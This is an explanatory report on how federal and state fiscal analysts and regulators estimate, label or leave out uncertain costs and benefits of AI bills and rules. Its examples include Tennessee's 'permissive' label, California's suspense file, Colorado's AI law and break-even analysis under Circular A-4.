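In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of a broad federal AI law. They wanted comments before formally introducing it, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). CBO normally scores a bill after a committee vote, and a discussion draft is still far from that stage.

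The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that an advanced AI model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come about in certain ways, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Licensed auditors would check whether developers had reduced this risk enough for the model's benefits to outweigh it, considering the probability and size of both. CBO's scores of AI bills leave out these quantities.

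If CBO scored the draft as it scored earlier bills, it would count the cost of staffing the proposed federal AI centre and treat the audits as a private-sector mandate. The draft also contains scholarships, fellowships and research awards in AI education. If Congress authorised as much for these as in H.R. 5351, they could make up most of the estimated spending, although the sections on catastrophic risk deal with much larger possible losses.

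On July 23, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the draft. Its requirements vary with the size of the developer and include independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). CBO will have to score the bill if a full committee approves it.

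### Are the zeros right?

Congress asks CBO how a bill would affect the federal budget, and most of these estimates seem to answer that question reasonably. One employee at NIST can write voluntary guidelines for about $1 million. The guidelines might prevent an expensive accident or have no effect, but writing them would not cost the government much more in either case.

An invented figure could increase deficits, because Congress can use a scored saving to pay for something else. Suppose a law already promised federal aid after AI accidents, and CBO credited a testing bill with removing a 1 percent yearly chance of a $10 billion payment. The bill would be scored as saving $1 billion over ten years, and its sponsors could use that saving to pay for a tax cut of the same size. If the true chance was 0.1 percent, the expected saving would be only $100 million. The two measures together would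 then add $900 million to expected deficits, and nobody could show from the accident record that CBO had been wrong.

A guess at the private cost of S. 3312 would have had a similar weakness. Opponents could have quoted a high figure and supporters a low one, though the Department of Commerce had not yet written any standards. CBO instead told senators what information was missing. Once the department proposed its standards, its analysts could have estimated the cost of compliance, but Congress would already have voted to make the standards compulsory.

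These arguments support leaving a number out, but they don't justify making the gap hard to see. In the December 2024 table, the mandates column has "Yes" for both S. 3312 and the orbital debris bill. CBO expected any extra cost to companies from the debris bill to be small, but it could not say whether the cost of S. 3312 would exceed $200 million. Readers could learn this difference only from the paragraph below the table. CBO's full cost estimates are clearer. The one for H.R. 8283 has "Yes, Under Threshold" on its first page.

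The argument for the zero scores also doesn't justify leaving out costs that CBO could have estimated. To estimate the cost of the agencies' work under S. 3312, CBO would have needed to predict staffing for a few departments, as it had done for NIST six weeks earlier when it scored H.R. 9720.

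## How do state fiscal offices record optional and unknown costs?

In February 2025, fiscal analysts in Tennessee reviewed SB 136, a bill on when members of city and county councils could attend meetings online. Each council could opt in or out by a two-thirds vote. The Tennessee Fiscal Review Committee's *SB 136* (2025) concludes that any "permissive" increase in local spending "cannot reasonably be determined". The label "permissive", which CBO's estimates don't have, means that a council could choose not to spend the money, and the rest means that the analysts had no estimate.

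### Tennessee's "permissive" costs

Tennessee's analysts call local spending or revenue "permissive" if it occurs only when the local government or another body chooses to act. Some permissive entries have a dollar figure. SB 751, another 2025 bill, would have added a regional development district to those the state helps fund. The analysts entered $995,000 a year as a state cost and the same amount as permissive local revenue.

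The analysts could not give a figure for SB 136. Council members who attended meetings online received no per diem, a daily allowance. The analysts expected no significant cost for councils that kept that rule. Spending would rise at any council that started paying the allowance, but the analysts did not know how many would do so, how much they would pay or when.

They could still have given an upper limit for each member, because the bill let members attend online only twice a year. If a council paid $100 a meeting, the bill would cost it at most $200 a year per member in allowances. The cost was almost certainly small, but a bill that might cost every city millions of dollars could receive the same label.

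The Tennessee Code's *Fiscal notes for revenue bills* (2018) requires analysts to estimate a bill's effect in dollars "if possible". If they investigate carefully and find that no dollar estimate is possible, they must say so in the fiscal note and give their reasons. They must also explain the assumptions behind any estimate, and they may not comment on the bill's merits.

Krista Lee Carsner, the executive director of Tennessee's fiscal office, described the choices that analysts face in slides for a training workshop. Carsner (2023), in *Understanding Fiscal Notes*, sorted fiscal effects into three types:

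| Type | When it applies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiable | Analysts have relevant data, past experience or published studies | A programme that another state already runs |
| Unquantifiable, or "no clue" | Analysts have no reasonable way to calculate the effect | A new liability for the state, or a bill with several if/then conditions |
| Unquantifiable with a point of reference | Analysts cannot estimate the total but know part of it | The cost of serving one person or building one prison |

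A point of reference is useful for technologies that few people have bought yet. Suppose a bill let counties use AI to sort emergency calls, and one county had paid $200,000 for such a system. Analysts might have no idea how many of Tennessee's 95 counties would buy one, but they could still report its price. Legislators could then work out that the total would be $2 million if ten counties bought it and $19 million if all of them did.

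The permissive label can also affect what happens to a bill. Tennessee's constitution requires the state to share the cost when a general law makes cities or counties spend more. Under the Tennessee Code's *Procedure for meeting requirement that state share increased expenditures*, the fiscal note must show whether a bill requires such spending. If it does, and the cost exceeds a set level, legislators must amend the bill so that the state pays a share. Under *Tenn. Code Ann. § 9-4-5303* (2026), the state's finance commissioner must also list all newly signed laws that require more local spending, with the costs from their fiscal notes where possible, before the finance committees approve the budget.

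A permissive cost does not trigger this procedure because the bill does not require it, which gives sponsors a reason to write "may" instead of "shall". A bill that required counties to test AI hiring tools for bias could force the state to fund the tests. If the bill only allowed the tests, the state would owe nothing, even if most counties ran them and spent almost as much.

Carsner told the workshop that fiscal notes should ideally give an unbiased and realistic picture of a bill's effect on state finances, but that in practice they were "the easiest way to KILL LEGISLATION". An analyst who guesses a high number for an unfamiliar technology may end a bill's chances, so using a label without a number can seem more neutral. But then legislators don't get the information the note is supposed to give them.

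The Tennessee General Assembly's *HB0777* (2015) would have made analysts presume that a bill had no significant cost unless its text explicitly required spending, so they would usually have recorded an unknown cost as zero. The fiscal-note statute contains no such rule.

Analysts also have little time to study a new technology. The Tennessee Comptroller of the Treasury's *Fiscal Review Committee Performance Audit Report* (2017) found that an office with 15 positions, two of them vacant, issued 1,212 fiscal notes and 1,330 memos on amendments in 2016. At the time, the law gave staff ten days for a note and one day for a memo on an amendment. Staff gave state agencies three business days to supply figures. Of the 40 notes the auditors checked, staff finished 33 late, and agencies replied late for 28.

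In practice, analysts often estimate the part of an AI bill that they can count. A 2024 bill set up an advisory council to recommend how Tennessee's government should use AI and what it should invest in. The Tennessee Fiscal Review Committee's *Fiscal Memorandum HB 2325* (2024) puts the cost at about $20,800 a year, all of it for members' travel, lodging and allowances. At $473 per person per meeting, the calculation was:

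4 legislators × 3 meetings × $473 = $5,676

8 appointed members × 4 meetings × $473 = $15,136

total = $20,812

This is a reasonable estimate of what the council's meetings would cost. The investments the council might recommend could cost far more, but legislators would have to approve that money separately.

### "Indeterminate" in Washington and "cannot be determined" in Texas

In Washington State, agencies write fiscal notes under instructions from the Office of Financial Management (OFM). OFM tells them to make assumptions and estimate even uncertain costs. An agency may call a cost "Indeterminate" only if no data support a reasonable set of assumptions. It should first try to get the missing information or call the bill's legislative contact.

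An agency that still has no estimate must choose between "less than $50,000" and "$50,000 or greater" before the computer system will send the note to OFM. The agency should also explain in words why it cannot make an estimate.

This forced choice keeps agencies from using "Indeterminate" to avoid judging the size of a cost. But the upper category has no limit, so it covers a $60,000 software licence as well as a $60 million lawsuit. Rare events are also hard to classify. Suppose a bill had a 99 percent chance of costing an agency nothing and a 1 percent chance of costing it $100 million. An official going by the most likely outcome would choose the lower category, while one going by the expected cost of $1 million would choose the upper one.

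In Texas, the Legislative Budget Board writes fiscal notes using estimates from agencies. Its note on HB 149, a 2025 bill to regulate AI, combines exact figures with an unknown. The bill banned some uses of AI and let the attorney general seek penalties. It also set up a regulatory sandbox, a programme that lets companies test AI systems with some legal protection and without the usual licences.

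The Texas Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025) gives a net cost of $24,937,448 over two years. Most of the money was for these items:

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Salaries for 20 new staff | About $2.3 million a year |
| AI experts for the attorney general's investigations and lawsuits | $4 million a year |
| Audits, support and cloud computing for the sandbox | $3 million a year |
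| The attorney general's complaint and case-management systems | $4.1 million in the first year |

The total is exact, but it includes rough estimates. The experts would cost $8 million over two years, a round number that depends on how many complicated cases the attorney general brings. The analysts expected each AI system in the sandbox to cost between $50,000 and $400,000. They included $1 million a year for audits and support, which would cover 20 systems at the lower price but only two at the higher one. Twenty systems at the higher price would cost $8 million a year.

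The board wrote that revenue from penalties and fees the attorney general might recover "cannot be determined" because it did not know their amount or timing. The costs that the note lists for 2027 add up to that year's net figure of $10,347,415, so the board in effect counted this revenue as zero. A legislator who read only the first page would see a precise net figure with no sign that the revenue side was incomplete.

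HB 149 appropriated no money, and agencies would not have to carry it out unless the legislature later provided some. The $24.9 million therefore resembled a federal estimate of spending subject to appropriation.

Two years earlier, in its *Fiscal Note, 88th Legislative Regular Session* (2023), the Texas Legislative Budget Board had found no significant cost in a bill to create an AI advisory council. It assumed that agencies could absorb the work with their existing staff and money. The two Texas estimates differ mainly because HB 149 gave officials far more to do, not because the board had come to see AI as more dangerous.

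### California's SB 53 and the suspense file

California's SB 53 was a 2025 bill on catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI models. The version that reached the Assembly's fiscal committee in August required large developers to publish safety protocols, report serious incidents and, from 2030, hire independent auditors. It also protected whistleblowers and called for a state agency to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute.

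Committee staff analyse the cost of bills in California's legislature. The California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) mixes estimates with unknowns:

| Who would pay | Purpose | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | Reviewing incident reports, investigating and enforcing | $1.1 million in 2025–26, then $2 million a year |
| Government Operations Agency | Planning CalCompute | $2.5 million in total, according to the agency |
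| University of California | Running CalCompute, if the state built it there | "Unknown but potentially significant" |
| Labor Commissioner | Enforcing whistleblower protections | "Unknown but potentially significant" |
| Courts | Hearing cases | Unknown, at about $1,000 per hour of courtroom time |

The Department of Justice based its estimate on eight staff and outside consultants, and told the committee that it could not do the work without new money. The Government Operations Agency could not break down its $2.5 million cost, which committee staff said could be anywhere from the high hundreds of thousands to the low millions of dollars.

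The two "potentially significant" costs were unknown for different reasons. The cost of running CalCompute depended on decisions the state had not made, such as the cluster's size and how much private donors would contribute. The Labor Commissioner's costs depended on how many developers broke the law and how many workers complained. As they did with the courtroom hours, committee staff could have added a point of reference for each, such as the yearly cost of an existing university cluster or the cost of one whistleblower investigation.

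The words "potentially significant" matter because of California's suspense file. The legislature's fiscal committees set aside bills above a cost threshold and decide on them together before a deadline, usually twice a year. The procedure was originally meant to let legislators weigh expensive bills against each other, according to the news organisation CalMatters (2026). In May 2026, the Senate's committee killed 90 of 332 bills and the Assembly's killed 169 of 637, about a quarter of each.

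The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Rules of Procedure* send a bill to the suspense file if it would cost the state's General Fund at least $50,000 in any year, or special funds at least $150,000. The California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *2025-26 Committee Rules* generally set the threshold at $150,000 for any fund. They also send a bill there, whatever its cost, if its main purpose is to create a task force, report or study.

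Neither set of rules mentions unknown costs, but the Senate's definition of a fiscal impact includes "cost pressures". Committee staff use this term for demands on the budget that a bill may create without directly requiring spending, such as the cost of running CalCompute. A bill can therefore go to the suspense file because of money the state might never spend.

A Senate hearing suggests that an unknown cost can be enough for a committee to set a bill aside. According to a CalMatters transcript, a Department of Finance official opposed an elections bill and said the Secretary of State expected an "unknown potentially significant" cost. The chair then called the bill a "suspense file candidate", and the committee set it aside without waiting for a cost figure. The official had also warned that the state might have to reimburse counties, so the unknown cost may not have been the only reason.

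SB 53 does not settle the question, because the Department of Justice's costs alone exceeded both thresholds. The California Senate Appropriations Committee voted six to none in April to place the bill on its suspense file (*Senate Appropriations Hearing Results*, 2025). The California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense Calendar* (2025) also lists it for August 20.

Nine days later, California's Assembly Appropriations Committee went through the 261 Senate bills on its suspense file, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2025). The committee's *Preliminary Results* (2025) list each bill's outcome. SB 53 passed, but the committee removed the independent audits and raised the size threshold for covered developers from $100 million to $500 million. The committee stopped SB 69, on an AI programme at the Department of Justice, by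 holding it. SB 243, on companion chatbots, passed without changes.

The published results give no reasons for the changes to SB 53. Removing the audits would have saved the state some work, since the attorney general would no longer have received summaries of them. But most of the savings would have gone to developers, who would otherwise have had to pay the auditors. The committee's analysis contained no estimate of what audits would cost developers or how much they might reduce the risk of a catastrophe. The Assembly committee's rules also limit authors' presentations to a bill's fiscal implications, so supporters had little opportunity at the hearing to explain the benefits of keeping the audits.

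### Colorado's AI law, note by note

In May 2024, Colorado passed SB 24-205, which regulated the use of AI in important decisions such as hiring, lending and health care. It required developers and users of these systems, including state agencies, to start assessing and managing the risk of discrimination in February 2026.

The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 24-205 Final Fiscal Note* (2024) concludes that the law required no appropriation. The Judicial Department disagreed and asked for $673,957 and 7.6 full-time staff in the first year, mostly for its probation service, and $650,241 and 7.3 full-time staff in the second.

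The department assumed the law covered any work that a computer did without a human, so many of its ordinary systems would need extra documents and risk assessments. It also expected people to appeal decisions, which would take up probation officers' time. The legislative staff thought the law's definition of an AI system was narrower. They added that agencies had until 2026 to review their systems and could ask for money in the annual budget.

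The staff reported the disagreement under "Departmental Difference" at the end of the note, while the summary on the first page said that the law needed no appropriation. The summary could have included both readings as a range from zero to about $674,000. The staff could also have calculated an expected cost, which would have been about $168,000 in the first year if they had given the department's reading a one in four chance.

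Companies that broke the law could owe up to $20,000 per violation. The staff wrote that they could not estimate this revenue because they did not know how many cases prosecutors would bring or how large the penalties would be. They gave the same reason in all three versions of the note, including the first, from April 2024, and a revision from May. They also assumed that developers and users would obey the law and that few new cases would reach the courts.

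#### A larger estimate in 2025

By August 2025 Governor Jared Polis wanted legislators to change the law before it took effect. He called a special session and told them that SB 24-205 "inadvertently imposes high costs" on the state, local governments and businesses. In a presentation, the state estimated that the law would cost its agencies $2.5 million to $5 million, according to Denver7's *Colorado's AI regulations will be under the microscope during special legislative session*. The governor's office told Denver7 that the Judicial Department now expected to need at least $1.4 million, about twice its earlier estimate.

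Representative Brianna Titone, one of the law's sponsors, told Denver7 that she did not understand the new figure, because she remembered a fiscal note with no appropriation and little effect on agencies. Governor Polis's office replied that appropriating money so long before the law took effect would have been unusual. Polis had already asked for a delay, so his administration had a reason to emphasise high costs. But Titone's confusion shows how easily legislators can take "no appropriation is required" to mean that a law will cost nothing.

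Legislators chose to delay the law until June 30, 2026. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025) explains why the 2024 note included no money. At the time, the law did not clearly apply to any existing state computer system. Most systems that determined eligibility for benefits, for instance, followed programmed rules and did not use generative AI. By 2025, many companies had added generative AI features to software that state agencies already used, and the state's technology office had begun to list these products and assess their risks.

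Meanwhile, the Judicial Department had asked for seven staff through the regular budget. Legislators on the Joint Budget Committee gave it half a position, accepting the department's view that the law covered a probation system that gives each person a risk score. Other agencies received no money specifically for the law.

That small award suggests that the narrow reading of 2024 was more accurate than the department's estimate. However, an appropriation shows what legislators agreed to pay, which may be less than the work costs. The department may have needed more staff, done the work with people it already had, or left some of it undone.

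#### What the baseline hid

The analysts scored the delay at $0. They used the 2025–26 state budget as the baseline and assumed that it contained what agencies needed to start complying with the law. If an agency needed more, it could ask for it in the next budget.

This created a circle. The 2024 note left the costs to the annual budget, and the 2025 note then treated that budget as evidence that the costs were covered, although only one agency had received money. As with federal scores, an error in the baseline carried over into every estimate that used it:

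| Bill | Main purpose | Estimated effect on state spending |
|---|---|---|
| SB 24-205 (2024) | Create the AI law | Possible increases with no dollar figure; no appropriation |
| SB 25B-004 (2025) | Delay the law | $0 |
| SB 25B-008 (2025) | Repeal the law | Saving of $66,745 a year after the first year |
| HB 25B-1008 (2025) | Replace the law with new disclosure rules | Saving of $66,745 a year after the first year |
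| SB 26-189 (2026) | Replace the law with rules on automated decisions | $56,286 in the first year, then $0 |

The governor's administration was warning of costs in the millions, but the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-008 Fiscal Note* (2025) estimates that repealing the whole law would save only $66,745 and half a position each year. A repeal could save only money already in the budget, which was for the half position at the Judicial Department. Neither this note nor the note on delaying the law gave legislators an estimate of what agencies would spend on it.

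Another unknown was how many more discrimination complaints people might file with the state under HB 25B-1008. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25B-1008 Fiscal Note* (2025) states that analysts could not determine the number, then assumes it would be minimal. The analysts had little time and called their analysis preliminary, but being unable to estimate the number is not evidence that it would be small.

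The 2026 bill, SB 26-189, proposed to replace SB 24-205. Companies would have to tell people when an automated system helped make an important decision about them, and people who received a bad result could ask for a human review. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) estimates the cost at $56,286, all in 2026–27, to pay a lawyer in the attorney general's office for about five months' work writing rules. The analysts again assumed that the state budget already covered other agencies' needs.

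The analysts also did not know when enforcement would begin. In April 2026 a federal court had ordered the attorney general not to start enforcing SB 24-205, or any law that amended it, until he finished the rules and the court ruled in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI. The analysts wrote that they could not estimate revenue from penalties, but the summary table shows it as $0. At the maximum penalty of $20,000, three violations would have brought in more than the bill's entire estimated cost.

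#### What analysts could have known

Some of the costs in Colorado were unknowable in 2024. Analysts could not have known which software companies would add generative AI to their products, or how many of those products state agencies would keep using. They also had no basis for predicting the number of lawsuits, since no other state had a similar law.

The scope of the definition was also uncertain, but the analysts could have shown both readings of it without forecasting the technology. They knew in 2024 that the Judicial Department read the law broadly, and they had its estimate for that reading. Because of the department's interpretation, the budget committee later funded a probation system that used available information to give people risk scores. The analysts did not connect that system's cost to the new AI features in office software.

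The analysts also assumed that companies would obey the law and that agencies could absorb the extra work. These assumptions may be sensible for a routine bill, because a few extra complaints hardly change an office's workload. They are riskier for the first law of its kind, when companies do not yet know what compliance requires and officials have no experience of enforcing it. For such a law, analysts could show the effect of wrong assumptions, for example by giving the cost of handling 100 cases.

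None of the fiscal notes on AI bills from Colorado, Texas or California estimates what companies would spend to comply, or what people would gain if fewer AI systems harmed them. Legislators therefore could not use the notes to test Polis's claim that SB 24-205 was expensive for businesses, or its supporters' claim that it would protect people from discrimination.

Tennessee has a partial exception for private costs. Its analysts must describe a bill's effect on commerce and jobs, with a dollar estimate if possible, when the bill goes to certain committees that deal with business. Legislators could learn from this what an AI bill would cost companies, but not the value of the harm it prevented, unless that harm also affected commerce or jobs.

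### States that check their old estimates

Some states compare their fiscal notes with what happened later. The Minnesota Legislative Budget Office's *Fiscal Note and Budget Item Follow-Up Report* (2025) found that Utah and Tennessee do this regularly, while many other states have only informal reviews. Utah's fiscal analysts check more than 200 budget items a year and publish how much each agency spent, how well the programme performed, and the agency's response.

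Tennessee's statute requires staff to review at least five laws from the previous five years after each regular session. They compare each law's actual cost with its fiscal note and look for the reasons behind any difference. Minnesota tried a similar review of four laws in 2022 but has not repeated it.

Tennessee's review in August 2025 included an optional programme that helped colleges reach young people who had been in foster care. Analysts had expected five colleges to take part, but 18 did, according to *Tennessee's New Legislation Increases Per Diem Rates and Expands Youth Education Programs* (2025), an AI-written summary of the committee's meeting. Analysts could easily make the same mistake with a bill that let local governments adopt a new technology, and a review would help them make a better guess the next time.

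These reviews are less useful for laws whose notes contain no number. Tennessee's staff could measure what councils spent under a law like SB 136, but they would have no original estimate to compare it with. Utah's review covers items in the budget, so a law like Colorado's SB 24-205, which passed without an appropriation, would probably not appear in it. A state could fix this by choosing to review some laws whose notes called a cost permissive, indeterminate or absorbable. Analysts would then learn how often costs with those labels turned out to be large.

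## What do regulators do when they cannot quantify a harm or a benefit?

A regulatory impact assessment is supposed to cover the effects on society that a budget score leaves out. For a new technology, agencies can often estimate what a rule would cost but not how much harm it would prevent. In these cases, US agencies follow Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget's guidance on regulatory analysis.

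### What Circular A-4 asks for

The circular asks agencies to state effects in dollars where they can. Where they can't, they should count effects in other units, such as injuries, if possible, and describe the rest in words. Suppose a rule made hospitals test AI diagnostic tools before using them. An agency could give the cost of the tests in dollars, estimate how many missed diagnoses the testing would prevent, and describe any gain in patients' trust.

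Agencies convert deaths into money using the value of a statistical life. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein ran the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews major rules for the White House, from 2009 to 2012. In *The Limits of Quantification* (2014), he explains that this value comes from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $90 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death.

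Under the circular, agencies should analyze uncertainty more thoroughly when a rule has larger consequences. For a smaller rule, describing the main uncertainties may be enough. An agency can also run a sensitivity analysis, changing one or more assumptions to find the point at which the result changes. If the hospital tests cost $50 million a year and each missed diagnosis cost $100,000, the rule would have to prevent more than 500 missed diagnoses a year for its benefits to exceed its cost.

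When a rule's effects exceed $1 billion a year, the circular requires a formal analysis with probabilities. For an air pollution rule, analysts might estimate probabilities for the change in emissions, its effect on air quality, the effect of cleaner air on health, and the value of better health. Where data are missing, they can ask experts for estimates. They can then combine the probabilities in a Monte Carlo simulation.

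### Which version is in force

The Biden administration revised the circular in November 2023. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the revision set a default rate of 2 percent a year for converting future effects into today's money. It also recommended a global view of costs and benefits, and kept advice on giving more weight to effects on poorer people. The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) notes that these changes generally made the analysis more favourable to regulation.

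Under the 2003 version, agencies should normally report results at discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. The rate matters most for harms far in the future. Preventing a $1 billion loss 50 years from now is worth about $372 million today at 2 percent, $228 million at 3 percent and $34 million at 7 percent.

In January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192 (Federal Register, 2025), which directed the budget office to revoke the 2023 version of the circular and reinstate the 2003 version. The Center for Progressive Reform, which supports stronger regulation, confirms that the office did so. The 2003 circular is therefore in force, although Stawasz argues in *OIRA's Bad Benefit-Cost Analysis* that reinstating it may have been unlawful.

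### A regulatory budget without benefits

The same order limits the costs that agencies can impose. An agency that proposes a new rule must identify at least ten to repeal. For fiscal year 2025, the savings from repeals had to be significantly greater than the total cost of new rules. From 2026, each agency has a yearly cost allowance.

Benefits do not count towards these limits. Suppose a rule costs companies $100 million a year and prevents accidents that would cost the public $300 million. If the agency repeals the rule, it gets credit for saving $100 million, although society is $200 million worse off. *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025) gives the example of safety rules that reduce medical bills. An agency that has always counted such savings as a benefit must not subtract them from its credit when it repeals the rule.

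Clark, then acting head of OIRA, also told agencies that an older order still requires them to weigh benefits against costs before they issue or repeal a rule. An agency might therefore conclude that an AI safety rule is well worth its cost and still have to find ten rules to repeal. Under his guidance, unquantified costs can count towards the limits, weighted by how significant and certain they are, but unquantified benefits cannot.

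The order exempts rules on national and homeland security. The agency must show that better security is the rule's main direct benefit, and OIRA must agree that the rule meets a further test, such as good cause to skip the usual public comments. A rule to stop AI models from helping people make biological weapons might qualify, but a rule against discrimination by AI hiring tools probably would not.

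In October 2025, OIRA gave agencies more room to use unquantified benefits when they deregulate. Its memo *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions* encourages them to consider the value of greater private freedom, and to describe it in words if they cannot measure it. It also warns them not to avoid quantifying effects when they can. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Implementing the Deregulatory Agenda* suggests that the memo's writers were divided on the value of cost-benefit analysis.

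Stawasz, a legal researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that the memo invites agencies to count the same benefit twice. If a repeal lets people buy a product they want, the ordinary analysis already includes what they would pay for it, so an agency that adds a separate benefit for "freedom of choice" counts that value again. He also points out that people who breathe dirty air or work in unsafe places lose some freedom when a rule that protects them is repealed.

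Some economists who favour cost-benefit analysis think the administration has largely set it aside. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026) write in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* that agencies have been told to choose rules for repeal by whether a statute requires them, without regard to costs and benefits. The legal scholar Dan Farber (2026) argues in *Regulatory Blind Spots* that agencies seem blind to key benefits of the rules they are rolling back.

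### Break-even analysis

When important effects have no figure, the 2003 circular tells agencies to do a "threshold" or break-even analysis. They calculate how large the unmeasured benefit would have to be for the rule to be worth its cost. If a rule costs C a year and reduces the yearly chance of a loss L, it breaks even when:

reduction in probability × L = C

smallest reduction that justifies the rule = C ÷ L

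The Department of Homeland Security used this method in 2011 for a proposed rule on sales of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can be made into a bomb. The department took the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing as its example of the loss. It valued the 168 deaths at $6 million each, or about $1 billion, and added direct costs such as replacing the building, for a total of $1.35 billion. The rule would cost about $95.5 million a year:

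$95.5 million ÷ $1.35 billion = 7.1 percent a year

The rule would therefore be worth its cost if it prevented one such attack every 14.1 years, a break-even rate of about 7 percent a year. The calculation required no estimate of how often terrorists would attack, but readers need one to judge the result, because a rule cannot prevent more attacks than would otherwise happen. There was one such attack in the 16 years before the proposal, which suggests a rate of about 6 percent a year. At that rate, even a rule that prevented every attack would fall slightly short of breaking even. But one attack is very little evidence, and the break-even rate would drop to 0.7 percent a year if the full cost of an attack were ten times as high.

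The break-even threshold was lower for a Coast Guard proposal on electronic readers for port workers' identity cards. The proposal would cost $26.5 million a year, and the average attack in the analysis would cost about $3.5 billion. To break even, the readers would have to prevent one attack every 131 years, which means reducing the annual chance of an attack by less than 1 percentage point. Nobody could check even this seemingly modest reduction against a record of attacks on ports.

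Break-even analysis is more persuasive when regulators have evidence about the risk. A 2011 rule that restricted truck and bus drivers' use of hand-held phones cost $12.1 million a year. With a statistical life valued at $6 million, the rule had to prevent about two deaths a year to break even. Regulators had research on the dangers of reaching for a phone and dialling while driving, so they had some basis for expecting the rule to prevent more deaths than that.

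The threshold also depends on C and L, which may be uncertain too. Sunstein considers a financial rule that might cost from $300 million to $5 billion, and a financial crisis that might cost from $150 billion to $51 trillion. With the highest cost and the smallest crisis, the rule must reduce the chance of a crisis by 1 in 30, which very few rules would do. With the lowest cost and the largest crisis, a reduction of 1 in 170,000 is enough, and almost any rule would achieve that.

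### Who can judge whether a rule meets the threshold?

Sunstein defends the method but thinks agencies should use it with more discipline. He argues that it works best when agencies can set a lower or upper bound on the benefit. If a rule costs $200 million and its benefits are worth at least that much, the agency can go ahead without an exact figure.

If an agency cannot put bounds on a benefit's value, Sunstein suggests comparing the benefit with something the agency has already valued. For example, preventing a nonfatal injury should not be worth more than saving a statistical life. If no comparison helps, the agency can state the conditions under which the rule would be justified. He concedes that this may not settle whether to act, but it shows what information is missing and lets people test the assumptions later.

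Sunstein applies these standards to a rule against rape in US prisons. The rule cost about $470 million a year, and the Department of Justice calculated that it would be justified if it reduced the number of victims by 1,671 a year, less than 1 percent of the total. Sunstein thinks the department was right to use this method but should have explained why it expected the rule to achieve that reduction.

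He also warns that agencies can make a threshold look trivial by dividing it into small amounts. In a rule on wheelchair access, the Justice Department calculated that one requirement would be worthwhile if users valued easier access to a toilet at about $2.20 a visit. Someone who uses a toilet at work twice a day, 300 days a year, makes 600 visits, which even at $2 each comes to $1,200 a year.

Dan Farber replied to Sunstein the same year in *Breaking Bad* (Farber 2014). He points out that agencies turn to break-even analysis when they are too uncertain to make an ordinary estimate, and that they may then be no better at setting bounds. Officials can also become overconfident about rare disasters, because they may approve similar projects for years without an accident. His examples of disasters that agencies failed to foresee include the September 11 attacks and the blowout of a deep-water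 oil well.

He is especially concerned about tail risks. Suppose a rule costs $100 million, and the harm it prevents has a 95 percent chance of being $50 million and a 5 percent chance of being $3 billion. The harm will probably fall below the cost, so an official who asks only whether the rule is likely to break even would reject it. But the expected harm is $197.5 million, almost twice the cost.

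Farber's objection applies more to how people use the threshold than to the calculation. An agency can compare the threshold with an expected value that includes the worst cases. But if its officials have already dismissed those cases, the calculation will not correct the omission.

### California's rules on automated decisions

California's privacy agency had to estimate the cost of new rules under the state's consumer privacy law. The rules would require some businesses to assess the risks of processing personal information. Businesses that used automated systems for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, would have to tell people about that use and in some cases let them opt out. The agency's estimate had to include what businesses would spend, whereas CBO considers private costs only when a bill imposes a mandate.

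The agency's economists multiplied a cost per business by the number of businesses. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), an analysis from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, sets out the steps. After talking to people in the industry, the economists assumed that a risk assessment would take 120 hours in the first year. They used an average wage of $56.40 an hour for lawyers, compliance officers and office staff:

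120 hours × $56.40 = $6,768 per business

They did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses under the privacy law would have to do the assessments, so they tried three cases:

| Case | Share of businesses | Number of businesses | First-year cost of risk assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 13,082 | $89 million |
| Middle | 50% | 26,163 | $177 million |
| High | 100% | 52,326 | $354 million |

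The economists averaged the three figures and got $207 million. For the rules on automated decisions, they assumed each business would need 240 to 360 hours of a programmer's time at $91.14 an hour, or about $22,000 to $33,000. The first-year total for those rules was $835 million. With $2 billion for cybersecurity audits and $369 million for other changes, the whole package would cost about $3.4 billion in its first year.

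AEI objects to the averaging. It argues that if a rule may apply to every business, the main estimate should assume that every business has to comply. The average in effect assumes that 58 percent of businesses are covered, although the economists had no evidence for that share. AEI also notes that small businesses may hire outside specialists, which at $148 an hour would raise the cost of a risk assessment from $6,768 to $17,760.

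A larger problem is that AEI's ten-year totals are far higher than the state's figures imply. AEI uses those figures to put the cost of the risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion. But the state expected $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million in each later year, or no more than $765 million over ten years. AEI's totals for automated decisions, $18 billion to $28 billion, are about ten times what the state's figures imply.

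AEI then asked three AI chatbots to play compliance officers and estimate the hours. For the first year of risk assessments, two of them gave 400 to 580 hours and the third gave 90 to 250. AEI took this as a sign that official estimates are too low. But the chatbots had no records of actual compliance, so their answers mainly show how much the estimate depends on who makes it.

The agency narrowed the rules in 2025. It cut its first-year estimate for automated decisions to $143 million because it expected about 90 percent of the businesses originally covered to be exempt. The reduction did not reflect better evidence about the cost of compliance.

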